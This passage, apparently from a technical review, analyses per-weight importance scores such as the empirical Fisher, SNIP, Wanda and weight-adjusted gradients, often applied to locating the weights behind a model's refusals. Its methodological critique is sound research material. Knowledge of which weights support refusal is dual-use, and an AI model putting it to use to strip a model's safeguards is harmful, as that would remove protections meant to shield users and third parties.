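Recorded outputs have a clearer weakness when some of them are wrong. Wiest trained small two-class networks after flipping 5% of the labels, and the mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total empirical score. The same could happen with a set of refusals that includes a few compliant answers by mistake. To correct for this, Wiest divides each example's squared gradient by the squared size of the error in the model's output, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Without that constant, both weights in the two-weight model would score 0.5, because each affects half of the examples. The correction raised accuracy on the image task by 2.0 points but made no clear difference on the language tasks.

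Confidently correct examples cause the opposite problem, since their gradients are close to zero. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) reverse the signs of the model's raw outputs before computing the gradients, so that these examples receive large scores. In their most favourable setting, final accuracy rose from 5.8% to 58.9%. They built their experiments on one of the libraries that square batch gradients, so the estimator in their baseline may account for part of the gain. When Wiest tried the method on the 200-class image task, it did slightly worse than ordinary EWC (56.9% against 59.8%), but it did much better on a task of outlining objects in images.

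### Reusing the averages that Adam keeps

After each batch, Adam updates its running average of squared gradients for each weight, v, as follows:

v ← 0.999 × v + 0.001 × (average gradient of the batch)²

Li and colleagues replaced the Fisher diagonal with v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. This takes no extra computation if the developers saved v. It differs from the usual score because Adam averages the gradient over a batch before squaring it, and because v includes gradients from earlier steps, when the weights were different. With a decay factor of 0.999, a squared gradient loses about 63% of its influence after 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues give 10,000 steps, which would be correct for a factor of 0.9999.

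They compared v with per-example empirical scores and with a simpler method in six settings:

| Setting | Per-example scores | Adam's average | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight T5 language models (accuracy, %) | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Merging text classifiers by another method (accuracy, %) | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Deleting 75% of an image classifier's weights (accuracy, %) | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
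| Training only selected weights of BERT-Large (average score) | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Predicting the best dataset to train on first (1 is perfect) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| EWC on Split CIFAR-100 (accuracy, %) | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 |

The differences in two rows are unstable. In the first row, Adam's average is more than four points higher, but the order reversed (59.0 to 55.1) when Li and colleagues merged each model's best checkpoint instead of its last. In the fifth row, per-example scores did better when the candidates included all datasets rather than only those of the same type.

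Adam's average clearly failed on one task, in which the network had to recognize digits under ten different scramblings of the pixels and also identify the scrambling. Accuracy was 48.3% with per-example scores, 46.7% with no penalty and only 29.6% with Adam's average. The scale of the scores also mattered. When λ stayed at the value that suited the per-example scores, EWC with Adam's average reached only 61.5% on Split CIFAR-100, no better than having no penalty.

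The main limitation of using v as a criticality score is that it depends on whatever data the model was training on. It can substitute for a score computed on refusals only if roughly the last thousand training steps consisted of refusals. Averages from general training measure sensitivity to general text, and developers rarely publish them with the model.

### How many examples

Researchers typically use a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, show how the error depends on this number when the outputs come from the model. With one output per input, the variance of a weight's estimated score is

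(1/N) × [variance between inputs + average variance between outputs for the same input]

The first term arises because the weight affects the network's output more for some inputs than for others. The second comes from drawing outputs at random, and the exact method removes it. That may be why the exact method with 500 examples performed about as well as sampling on the full dataset.

Soen and Sun note that the second term disappears as the model's predictions become certain. But the score itself shrinks too, and for a ranking the error relative to the score matters more. Take a yes-or-no model that gives one answer probability p on every input, and suppose every input depends on the weight equally. The variance of a single squared gradient, divided by the square of the true score, is then

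(2p − 1)² / (p(1 − p))

At p = 0.75 this is 1.33, so about 130 examples reduce the standard error to 10% of the score. At p = 0.99 it is 97, and the same accuracy requires about 9,700 examples, because nearly all of the score comes from the 1% of cases where the unlikely answer occurs. A sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing no such case, which makes the estimate 99 times too small.

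Recorded outputs have a similar problem if the model's probabilities match the data. This complicates research on refusals, since a well-trained model may be almost certain to refuse most of the prompts in the dataset.

Choosing only the top of the ranking makes the noise worse. The top 0.001% of eight billion weights is 80,000 weights, and some will be included because their scores are too high by chance. Researchers can check for this by splitting the examples in half, ranking the weights separately on each half, and counting how many appear in both top groups. If the overlap is small, they need more examples. A large overlap shows that the ranking is repeatable but not that it is unbiased, because both halves share any bias in the choice of outputs.

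### Which tokens count

An example for a language model usually consists of a prompt and a response, and each token has its own loss. If the total loss includes the prompt tokens, the score measures how the weights affect the prediction of the user's words as well as the model's. Researchers studying refusals would normally count only the response tokens, and perhaps only the first few if those determine whether the model refuses.

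They also have to decide when to square. Write g₁, g₂ and so on for a weight's gradients on successive tokens. Squaring the gradient for the whole response gives

(Σ gₜ)² = Σ gₜ² + 2 × Σ gᵤ·gₜ

where the last sum runs over all pairs of positions with u before t. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) proves that this last sum averages to zero if the model writes the response itself. Once the text up to position t is fixed, gᵤ is fixed too, while gₜ averages to zero over the model's predictions for the next token. Squaring the whole response and adding up the squares for each token then give the same result on average, though not for any single response.

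This proof doesn't cover recorded responses. If a human writer's style differs from the model's, the gradient for a weight may have the same sign at many positions. A response of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs of positions, so the pairs could contribute far more than the individual squares. The score would then largely measure the difference in style. *ISOPO* (2025), a training method that squares each token's gradient separately, assumes that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. Wiest keeps the recorded text as context but samples one token from the model at each position of the answer, which avoids both this assumption and generating new responses.

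Response length also affects the score. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) averages the loss over tokens before squaring the gradient, as FIRM does. Suppose every token has a squared gradient of about the same size s and the cross terms between pairs of tokens cancel. A response of T tokens then contributes s/T if the loss is an average over tokens, and T × s if it is a sum. A 10-token refusal therefore counts 20 times as much as a 200-token one with averaging, but one-twentieth as much with summing. On a dataset that mixes short refusals with long explanations, the two methods could rank the same model's weights quite differently.

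### Ranking by layer or across the network

The last step is to decide which weights to rank against each other. FISH Mask, the method behind the BERT-Large row in the table of Adam results, ranks all the network's weights together and trains those with the highest scores. The alternative is to select the same percentage of weights from every layer.

Ranking all weights jointly and ranking them within each layer can select very different weights. If scores run from 1 to 2 in one layer and from 0.01 to 0.02 in another of equal size, the top half of a joint ranking contains only weights from the first layer. Ranking by layer selects the top half of each, even though the second layer's scores are a hundred times lower. A joint ranking is the natural choice if scores are comparable across layers, and ranking by layer is safer if the differences come from scale or noise.

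The noise in the estimate varies by layer. Soen and Sun drew 5,000 outputs for a single input in a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits, and found that the variance of the squared-gradient estimate was largest in the last layer. When all layers are ranked together using few examples, more weights from the last layer than from the other layers may therefore rank high by chance.

For the last layer, averaging second derivatives gives the Fisher information with no noise from sampling outputs. The raw outputs are linear in that layer's weights, so, as in the two-weight model, the second derivative of the loss doesn't depend on which output the researchers draw. In the first three layers of the digit network, though, squared gradients gave a more accurate estimate than second derivatives.

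## Nudging, deleting and rescaling a weight

Premise 5 is that a disturbance changes all the weights by a similar amount. Adding noise of the same strength to every weight meets this condition, but deletion doesn't, because it changes a weight of 2 by 2 and a weight of 0.001 by only 0.001. Rounding changes each weight by its own rounding error, and a 1% increase changes large weights more than small ones.

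The criticality score leaves out the size of the change to each weight, so it ranks weights by the resulting harm only if all the changes are the same size. If the sizes differ, researchers have to include them in the formula.

### A score for each kind of change

Near a minimum, moving one weight by δ raises the loss by about ½·h·δ², where h is the curvature along that weight. Replacing δ with the size of a particular change gives a score for that change. The usual score for percentage changes uses the gradient instead of the curvature. If a weight w grows by a small fraction ε, it moves by ε·w, and the loss on each example changes by about ε·w·g, where g is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to w.

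| Change | Distance the weight moves | Score | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal small nudges | The same for every weight | Average squared gradient | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Deletion | w | ½·h·w² | 0.057 | 0 |
| Equal percentage changes | A fixed fraction of w | Average of (w × gradient)² | 0.113 | 0 |
| Rounding to whole numbers | The rounding error e | ½·h·e² | 0.0005 | 0 |

The last two columns show each score for the two-weight model at its best fit, where w1 is 1.10 and w2 is 0. The rows use different scales, so scores are only comparable within a row.

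The criticality score ranks w2 first and the other three scores rank w1 first, but none of them is wrong. A small nudge to w2 raises the loss more than an equal nudge to w1. However, deleting w2 does not raise the loss, while deleting w1 raises the average loss by 0.065. The deletion formula predicts an increase of 0.057, which is a little low because the formula keeps the curvature fixed at 0.094, while the true curvature rises to 0.125 as w1 approaches zero.

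The deletion and percentage scores give the same ranking if the average squared gradient, I(w), is used to estimate the curvature. The percentage score, the average of (w × gradient)², equals w² × I(w), which is then twice the deletion score.

Rounding can resemble either nudging or deletion. Suppose every weight is rounded to a grid with the same spacing s, and the errors are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. The average squared error is then s²/12 for every weight, so the criticality score ranks the weights correctly. If one group of weights has twice the spacing of another, its expected harm is four times as large for the same score. If a weight is smaller in magnitude than half the spacing, rounding deletes it by setting it to zero.

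Even multiplied by w², the score badly underestimates the effect of deleting a weight when the model is very confident. In the earlier case where all four examples in the first group have the answer yes and w1 has grown to 10, deleting w1 raises the average loss by 0.35. The deletion formula predicts a rise of 0.001 with the true curvature and 0.00000005 with squared gradients. Both predictions are too low because they use only measurements at w1 = 10, where the loss is almost flat, and the loss becomes steep only much closer to zero.

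### Scores from pruning

In 1989, *Optimal Brain Damage* ranked weights for pruning by ½·h·w², where w is the weight and h is the curvature of the loss with respect to it. Later methods kept the weight in the score but replaced the curvature with quantities that are easier to compute.

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) multiplies each weight w by a hypothetical switch c, which is normally 1. Setting c to 0 deletes the weight. The paper computes how fast the loss L changes as c moves away from 1, which avoids having to try every switch. By the chain rule, this rate is w × dL/dw. *SNIP* ranks the weights by the absolute value of this rate and explicitly distinguishes it from the plain gradient, dL/dw, which describes the effect of adding a fixed amount to the weight.

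They deleted weights before training, when the average gradient is usually far from zero. After training, gradients from different examples largely cancel, as described earlier, because the method averages the gradient over a batch before taking the absolute value.

Taking the absolute value also hides whether deleting a weight would help. If w1 has drifted up to 3, its SNIP score is 0.30 before normalization, but deleting it would lower the average loss by 0.05. Lee and colleagues keep such weights on purpose, because a connection with a strong effect in either direction is useful to an untrained network. That reason doesn't apply to someone asking which weights a trained model relies on. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) nonetheless applies the score to trained image models, to look for the small subnetworks that compute particular features.

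In *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018) wanted a faster network for predicting where people look in a picture. Their score for a weight w is its criticality score, the average of the squared per-example gradients, multiplied by ½·w². They assumed that the network was at a minimum and so dropped the slope term. Pruning got worse when they put it back.

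Theis and colleagues mostly removed whole feature maps (the grids of numbers that an image network passes between layers) and gave each map a switch. Every switch starts at 1, so the factor w² disappears and the deletion score is half the average squared gradient for the switch. Nudging and deletion therefore rank switches the same way, though they can rank weights differently. On a small digit-recognition network, the method cut computation to 10% of the original, with an error of 0.79% compared with 0.80% before. They warn that retraining can hide bad pruning decisions in a network this small.

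A widely used score for language models needs no gradients at all. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which multiplies the absolute value of a weight by the size of the input it receives:

score = |w| × √(sum of x² over the tokens in a sample of text)

The input matters because a few features inside large language models are about 100 times larger than typical ones. A weight of 0.5 on an input of 100 contributes 50 to a neuron's sum, while a weight of 2 on an input of 1 contributes 2. Deleting the smallest weights first would remove the 0.5, even though that changes the sum more.

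Wanda is a deletion score with a different loss, the squared change in a neuron's sum, added up over the tokens. Deleting a weight w with input x changes the sum by w × x, so this loss is the square of the Wanda score. Wanda compares each weight only with others feeding the same neuron, and deletes the same share of each neuron's weights.

Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-7B without retraining. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% when they deleted the smallest weights. SparseGPT, a slower method that also adjusts the remaining weights, reached 54.9%. For LLaMA-65B, accuracy with Wanda fell by only 0.3 points. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a report on compressing a Polish language model, still describes Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT.

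Wanda is less suited to finding the weights behind a particular behaviour, because it measures how much a neuron's output would change but not whether later layers use that output to refuse a request. A gradient of the refusal loss includes the effect of later layers, which is the main reason to accept the extra computation.

### Changing the units

Suppose that x1 in the two-weight model is a length of one centimetre. Recording it in millimetres instead changes x1 to 10 and the best value of w1 to 0.11, but leaves every prediction the same. The gradient for w1 is the prediction error times the input, so it becomes ten times as large. The criticality score of w1 therefore rises a hundredfold, from 0.094 to 9.4, and w1 now ranks above w2, which still scores 0.125.

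The new ranking is correct for nudges. Moving w1 from 0.11 to 0.12 now has the same effect that moving it from 1.10 to 1.20 had before the rescaling, so noise of a fixed strength does more harm when added to w1. But the model doesn't depend on w1 more than it did before, because it still computes exactly the same function.

The deletion score stays at 0.057, because w² shrinks by a factor of 100 and the curvature grows by the same factor. A change of units therefore cancels out of ½·h·w², though it does affect a ranking by size. Lee and colleagues object that both rankings depend on the scale of the weights, but they are right only about the ranking by size. Rounding is affected, however. On a whole-number grid, w1 = 0.11 now rounds to 0, so rounding it does as much harm as deleting it.

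Deep networks contain such choices of units throughout, because they multiply weights along the path from input to output. Take a path with an input of 1 and weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, so that the output is their product, 1. The gradient of the output with respect to each weight is the product of the other two:

| Weight | Gradient | Squared gradient | Weight × gradient | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
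| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

The smallest weight has the largest gradient, and its squared gradient is 10,000 times that of the largest weight. Yet deleting any of the three weights stops the signal completely, so weight times gradient correctly gives all three the same score. The squared gradient correctly ranks the weights by the effect of equal nudges. Adding 0.05 to the smallest weight raises the output by 50%, while adding 0.05 to the largest raises it by 0.5%.

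*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) describes the same freedom in networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative sum and pass a positive sum on unchanged. Multiplying all the weights into a neuron by a positive number λ and dividing all the weights out of it by λ leaves the network's output unchanged. However, the criticality scores of the incoming weights are divided by λ², and those of the outgoing weights are multiplied by λ². Wanda's ranking does not change, because the rescaling multiplies its scores for all the weights into the neuron by the same number, and Wanda compares those weights only with each other.

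### Rescaling a language model

Language models allow similar rescalings in their attention heads. A head selects which earlier tokens to read by multiplying a "query" from the current token by a "key" from each earlier one. Separate weight matrices produce the queries and the keys. Multiplying the query weights by c and dividing the key weights by c leaves these products, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged.

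Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, examined what this does to rankings of heads by gradient size. Let A be the sum of squared gradients over a head's query weights and B the sum over its key weights. After the rescaling, the head's total is

A/c² + B·c²

This total grows without limit as c grows, so one can put the heads in any order by choosing a separate c for each. Kim proves this for any set of components that can be rescaled independently and have nonzero gradients. The same formula holds for criticality scores summed over a head, because rescaling multiplies the gradient on every example by the same factor.

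Kim then tested 66 attention layers in language classifiers, comparing each with a rescaled copy that made the same predictions. In the median case, the two versions shared only one of their three top-ranked heads. Kim also pruned the lowest-ranked 15% of heads from 14 pairs of models. The largest accuracy gap was in an ELECTRA model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The two rankings differed in four of the 22 heads to be removed. Accuracy after pruning was 50.92% with the original model's ranking, about what guessing would give, and 94.84% with the rescaled model's.

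Kim chose the rescalings to test the method. The published models Kim checked were less unbalanced, and making their paired matrices equal in size required factors between 0.84 and 1.08. Mild rescalings of another pair of matrices in the attention heads still produced a gap of 17.9 points on a paraphrase task, but less than one point on the film reviews. Engineers also rescale models before quantization, for example to move large values from the activations into the weights. Anyone choosing which weights to keep at high precision should therefore compute the scores after this rescaling, at the scale at which the weights will be rounded.

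Three remedies made the top three heads match between versions of a model in all 66 layers: measuring the effect of removing each head, multiplying the size of the weights by the size of their gradients, and balancing the paired matrices before computing gradients. Kim points out that matching rankings are not necessarily good. In some cases, the rankings for both versions picked the same heads to remove, but removing them still hurt accuracy.

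A more common repair is to put the scores of each layer on a common scale. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026), on protecting weights while a model learns new tasks, converts the scores in each layer to a range from 0 to 1:

(score − lowest score in the layer) / (highest score in the layer − lowest score in the layer)

Dividing each score by the largest score in its layer cancels any factor that multiplies all the scores in that layer. It doesn't cancel the effect of rescaling queries against keys, because both lie in the same layer. It also gives the top weight in every layer a score of 1, even if the layer contributes little to the behaviour.

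### Weight-adjusted gradients

Datta and colleagues use weight times gradient to look for the few weights whose loss would break a language model. They define the weight-adjusted gradient (WAG) of a weight as

WAG = −w × dL/dw

and prove three theorems about it. Apart from the minus sign, WAG is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logarithm of |w|, so a step of a given size means the same percentage change for every weight. If each weight changes by a small fraction εᵢ, the loss changes by approximately −Σ εᵢ × WAGᵢ. And if the εᵢ have a fixed total size r (the square root of the sum of their squares), the largest possible increase is approximately r times the length of the list of WAG values. To cause this increase, each weight has to change in proportion to its own WAG, with the opposite sign.

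The experiments ranked all the weights in the linear parts of the attention and feed-forward layers together and set a small number to zero. Three models were tested this way on programming, arithmetic and common-sense questions. With about 1,500 weights masked by WAG, or one in two million, LLaMA3.2-3B scored close to zero on most of the tests. Masking the same number by gradient alone or by weight alone did not cause this collapse. In one example, Qwen3-4B had to divide $20 among four children. With 8,000 large-WAG weights removed, it repeated the name "Greg" over and over, while the versions masked by gradient or weight solved the problem.

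This is strong evidence that a tiny set of weights can be indispensable, and that the plain gradient doesn't identify it. It is weaker evidence against the criticality score, because masking sets weights to zero, which favours a score that includes the weight's size. A weight of 0.0001 with an enormous gradient may be very sensitive to noise, but zeroing it changes it by only 0.0001. A test that added equal amounts of noise to the weights could have favoured the gradient.

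The gradient baselines also differed from the criticality score. The main comparison selected the weights with the highest and lowest signed gradients, and an appendix added those with the largest absolute gradients. None of these baselines averaged the squared gradients of individual examples, so they could miss weights whose gradients have opposite signs on different examples.

The theorems don't fully explain the collapse either. They cover small percentage changes, and deletion is a change of −100%. If we apply the second theorem anyway, with ε = −1, the predicted change in the loss from deleting a weight is its WAG value. Deleting the weights with the highest values should then raise the loss, and deleting those with the lowest, most negative values should reduce it. But deleting either group caused collapse. The sign of the slope evidently mattered little, and the curvature term, ½·h·w²,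 may have caused much of the collapse. This term would tend to be large for weights with a large positive or negative w × gradient.

Rounding produced a much smaller advantage. Datta and colleagues stored 5% or 10% of the groups of weights at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4 bits, then averaged the results of two programming tests:

| How they chose the groups to keep | LLaMA3.2-3B (%) | Gemma3-12B (%) |
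|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.2 | 52.3 |
| Largest weights | 29.7 | 52.7 |
| Curvature-based deletion score | 34.8 | 52.4 |
| Absolute WAG | 35.2 | 53.3 |

WAG and the curvature-based score differ by 0.4 and 0.8 points, less than the standard errors of the WAG results (1.6 and 1.3). WAG clearly beat random choice on LLaMA, but on Gemma the choice of groups made little difference. Both scores in the last two rows estimate the effect of deleting or rescaling a weight, which differs from the effect of rounding it.

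### A score that no change of units can affect

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, went further and proposed a score that stays the same however one re-expresses a weight. They call it FI, for "first-order local influence". An earlier version of the paper (2025) once expands the abbreviation as "Fisher Information", which is a different quantity. For a single weight,

FI(w) = (d log p/dw)² / F(w)

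where p is the probability of the answer the model currently prefers, and F(w) is the true Fisher information on that example. FI compares how much the preferred answer's log-probability changes with how much the predictions change overall. If a change of units makes every gradient ten times as large, the top and the bottom both grow by a factor of 100, and FI stays the same.

The division removes more than the units, as a model with two possible answers shows. Let z′ be the derivative of the model's raw output with respect to w. As in the comparison of the empirical and true Fisher, the squared gradient for an answer with probability p is (1 − p)²·z′², and the true Fisher information is p(1 − p)·z′². Dividing the first by the second gives

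FI(w) = (1 − p)² z′² / (p(1 − p) z′²) = (1 − p)/p

The formula no longer contains the weight, so on a given example every weight that has any effect gets the same score, however large or small that effect is. If every weight affects every example, all the weights tie and the score can't rank them. In the two-weight model, FI is 1/3 on the examples that use w1 and 1 on those that use w2. These values differ only because the model's predictions are less certain on the second group.

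Scoring weights in groups could avoid this, but Dai and colleagues score each one separately. In their appendix, they count one dimension per weight and three per pixel (red, green and blue). They avoid an exact tie because their multiple-choice questions have four options. With more than two options, (1 − p)/p becomes an upper limit on the score. A weight reaches this limit if changing it multiplies the probabilities of all the other options by the same factor, and scores lower if it also shifts probability among them. FI then depends on which options a weight affects but still not on how strongly, so halving the weight's effect on every option leaves its score unchanged.

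The experimental results are therefore surprising. On geography questions from the MMLU benchmark, zeroing the 1% of weights with the highest FI pushed accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. Zeroing 5% at random had little effect. (The earlier version of the paper names the model as Qwen2, and the later one as Qwen2.5.)

The difference between zeroing top-FI weights and zeroing random ones was less consistent in other tests. Dai and colleagues also compared each model's written answers before and after zeroing 6% of its weights, using a measure of word overlap on which 1 means identical wording. Qwen2-7B scored 0.09 with the top-FI weights zeroed and 0.41 with random ones zeroed, but Llama2-13B scored 0.52 and 0.59. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, which answers questions about images, zeroing 3% of the weights by FI reduced accuracy by only 2 to 5 points more than random zeroing did. At 15%,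 the gap was 31 to 43 points.

Since FI does not measure the strength of a weight's effect, something else must explain the damage. The top-scored weights may cluster in a few matrices, and removing many weights from the same few matrices may do more harm than removing the same number across the whole network. Dai and colleagues could check this by drawing the random weights from the same matrices in the same proportions. They compared FI with SNIP and plain gradients when they disturbed the inputs, but only with random choice when they zeroed weights, so it is unclear whether an ordinary deletion score such as ½·w² × I(w) would have found more damaging weights.

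## Separating one behaviour from general ability

Weights that matter for all text can score high on any target data. Premise 1 of the argument for the score is that the loss captures the behaviour, so a rise in the loss means that the behaviour has got worse. The behaviour can get worse because the model has lost a general ability. For example, damage to a model's grammar makes it worse at refusing, and raises the loss on refusals, arithmetic and news articles alike.

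When Wu and colleagues damaged the weights with the highest raw scores on theory-of-mind questions, the model also became significantly worse at predicting ordinary text. They suspected that these weights included some for language in general as well as some for the task. The usual remedy is to compute a second set of scores on general data and look for weights that score high only on the target data.

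### Subtraction, set difference and ratio

Al Hakim and colleagues subtract one score from the other:

I_target − β × I_general

where β is a positive number that they choose. For safety, their general data were ordinary instructions in the same single-turn format as the harmful requests. Matching the format is sensible, because otherwise the contrast could also pick out weights that handle conversations rather than refusals.

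Wu and colleagues use a set difference. They take the list of top target weights and remove every weight that is also on the general list.

A ratio is the third option. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use one to make a model forget some facts (the forget set) while keeping others (the retain set). They train a copy of the original model on the forget set alone and record how far each weight moves. Subtracting those movements from the full model removes the unwanted facts but damages the others too, so they first multiply each weight's movement by

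W = (f + ε) / (f + r + 2ε)

Here f and r are the weight's squared gradients on the forget and retain sets, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. W is near 1 if f dominates, near 0 if r dominates, and 1/2 if they are equal. Ranking weights by W gives the same order as ranking them by (f + ε)/(r + ε).

Cai and colleagues tested this on questions about 200 invented authors, using a Llama model with about one billion weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's score for reproducing retained text rose from 0.21 with plain subtraction to 0.41 with the ratio. Its score for reproducing the text it was meant to forget rose only from 0.06 to 0.08. A model that had never seen the forget set scored 0.75 on the retained text and 0.06 on the forget set. Some of the gain may come from making the edit smaller, since W is always below 1. Multiplying every movement by the same constant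 also gave reasonable results, but only when they chose the constant well.

Their algorithm, as written, squares the gradient of the average loss, so gradients of opposite sign from different examples can cancel. They compute this gradient on the original model, which has not yet learned either set of facts, so the average gradients are probably not close to zero.

The three methods can disagree completely, as four imaginary weights show:

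| Weight | Target score | General score | Target − general | Target ÷ general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 30 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 50 |
| D | 8 | 20 | −12 | 0.4 |

If we want only one weight, subtraction with β = 1 picks B and the ratio picks C. The set difference with top-1 lists keeps A, because A ranks first on the target data and D ranks first on the general data, even though A matters almost as much for general text. With top-2 lists, both lists would contain A and D, so the set difference would be empty.

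Subtraction suits changes of a fixed size, while the ratio suits changes whose size can be adjusted. If the scores equal the curvatures, the harm from a change δ is ½·δ² times the score. Changing B then does six times as much harm to the target behaviour as changing C by the same amount. But a researcher who can choose the size of the change could move C about 2.4 times as far as B, which would do the same harm to the target behaviour and only 60% as much to general ability.

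The case for any contrast is weaker if the aim is protection, because keeping A exact prevents more harm to the target behaviour than keeping any of the others exact, and it also helps general ability.

Noise affects the methods differently. If every score has a standard error of 10%, the difference for A is 1 ± 1.3, so its sign is uncertain, while the difference for B is 2.9 ± 0.3. The ratio is unreliable when the general score is close to zero, as it is for a weight that happens to have no effect on the general examples. A larger ε makes the ratio more stable, but it can also change the ranking. With ε = 0.01, the ratio is 27.4 for B and 25.5 for C, so B now ranks first.

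### Why β = 1 is not neutral

Setting β to 1 gives the two datasets equal weight only if their losses have the same scale. Suppose we measure the target loss with logarithms to base 2 and the general loss with natural logarithms. The target loss becomes 1.44 times as large and the target scores 2.08 times as large. Subtraction now gives A 11.8 and B 6.1, so A ranks first, although the model has not changed. C still has the highest ratio, because every ratio has grown by the same factor (if ε is negligible), and the set difference still selects A.

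In the original units, subtraction selects A when β is below 0.79, B when β is between 0.79 and 27.8, and C when β is above 27.8.

Differences in text length can affect the scores much more than the base of the logarithm does. Long texts get higher scores if researchers sum the loss over tokens and lower scores if they average it. With 500-token general passages and 10-token refusals, the difference could be a factor of 50 in either direction. With β = 1, the general score would far outweigh the target score if the loss is summed, but barely affect it if the loss is averaged.

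The score's scale matters less when EWC uses the score as a penalty because, as Wiest notes, the penalty strength λ can absorb any factor that multiplies the loss on all examples equally. In a subtraction, only β can absorb such a factor.

Researchers could instead divide each set of scores by its total before subtracting. This cancels the units, but the result still isn't neutral because a few weights with huge general scores can dominate the total. In the example, dividing by the totals is equivalent to setting β to 0.74, which selects A. Reporting the selected weights for several values of β would be more informative.

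### How repeatable the remaining weights are

If a contrast isolates the weights behind refusals, different collections of harmful requests should lead to roughly the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, checked this with ten datasets of 128 examples each and four chat models. They used SNIP and Wanda scores rather than squared gradients. For each method they counted the weights that appeared on all ten lists and divided by the number that appeared on at least one:

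| Score | Overlap of the ten lists | Overlap after removing top general weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |

The ranges cover different models and list lengths. Ten random lists, each holding 1% of the weights, would have almost no weights in common, so the overlap here is clearly more than chance. The test is also strict, because a weight counts only if it appears in all ten lists. But the overlap falls sharply once the general weights are removed, which suggests that they made up much of it. Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable set of safety weights that is independent of the dataset.

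They also built datasets from a single type of harm each, such as drugs or cybercrime, and found that datasets with more similar content gave more similar SNIP and Wanda lists, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. A list computed from drug-related requests may therefore partly reflect how the model processes text about drugs. General data on the same topics, such as harmless questions about medicines, would remove more of this topic effect than a general collection of instructions would.

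### What squaring hides

Squaring stops positive and negative gradients from cancelling in the average, but it also hides whether a weight supports the behaviour or works against it. Suppose two weights both equal 2 and their gradients on the refusal loss are −0.5 and +0.5. Deleting the first raises the loss by about 1, so that weight supports refusal, while deleting the second lowers the loss by about 1, so that weight works against refusal. Both have a squared gradient of 0.25, so a list of top "safety weights" can include weights that push the model towards complying.

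Cai and colleagues' multiplier W ignores the sign of the gradient, so it shrinks a change that raises the loss on the retain set as much as an equally large change that lowers it. They say that importance doesn't depend on the gradient's direction, but the problem they set out to solve does. They found that, for most of the 30 weights that plain subtraction increased the most, the change went in the direction that raises the retain-set loss.

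Averaging the gradients without squaring them would keep their signs, but near a minimum of the loss these averages are close to zero. A perturbation test that moves the selected weights in both directions would show which direction weakens the behaviour.

### Losses that are not log-probabilities

One can square and average the gradients of any differentiable loss. Wiest points out that the result is the empirical Fisher only if the loss is a negative log-probability. For other losses, such as the difference between two losses, which Al Hakim and colleagues use for fairness, the score still measures how much a small change in a weight changes the loss on each example. But it loses its theoretical link to the Fisher information, and so to changes in the model's predictions.

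Changing the loss can alter the ranking of weights even if the new loss still orders the model's possible predictions on each example from best to worst in the same way. Replacing the usual loss L with L², for example, preserves that order, but by the chain rule it multiplies each gradient by 2L and each squared gradient by 4L². At the best fit of the two-weight model, the score of w1 rises from 0.094 to 0.548 and that of w2 from 0.125 to 0.240, so w1 overtakes w2. The single "no" example, which has the largest loss, now accounts for almost all of w1's score.

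### When one reply stands for a behaviour

Many researchers compute the loss on a fixed reply, such as "I cannot help with that". This loss depends on the probability of those exact words, but a model can refuse in thousands of ways.

A model might refuse a request with probability 0.98 and, when it refuses, use the recorded wording with probability 0.02. Suppose one weight controls whether the model refuses or complies, another controls the wording, and both affect their raw outputs equally strongly. The gradient of the log-probability of the recorded reply is then 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 for the refusal weight and 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 for the wording weight. After squaring, the wording weight scores 2,400 times as high, although changing it would never make the model comply.

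Drawing replies from the model's own predictions gives the two weights almost equal scores, about 0.02 each. This is much better, but it still doesn't single out the weight that controls refusal. To do that, the loss has to treat all refusals alike. One way is to have a judge rate the model's replies for safety, as Qi and colleagues do.

### When the model has learned the behaviour too well

The refusal weight in this example scores so low because the model is already almost certain to refuse. Liu and Chang derive this effect, known as saturation, for the last layer of a classifier. There, the score of a weight w for class k is the average of

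(p − y)² × (dz/dw)²

where p is the predicted probability of the class, y is 1 if the class is correct and 0 if not, and z is the raw output for the class. If the model gives the correct class probability 0.99, the first factor is 0.0001. At probability 0.5 it is 0.25, or 2,500 times as large. When Liu and Chang averaged the scores over all the training images of one class, the map of the last layer came out almost blank.

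Drawing the outputs from the model reduces the effect. In a yes-or-no model, the factor becomes p(1 − p), which is only about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

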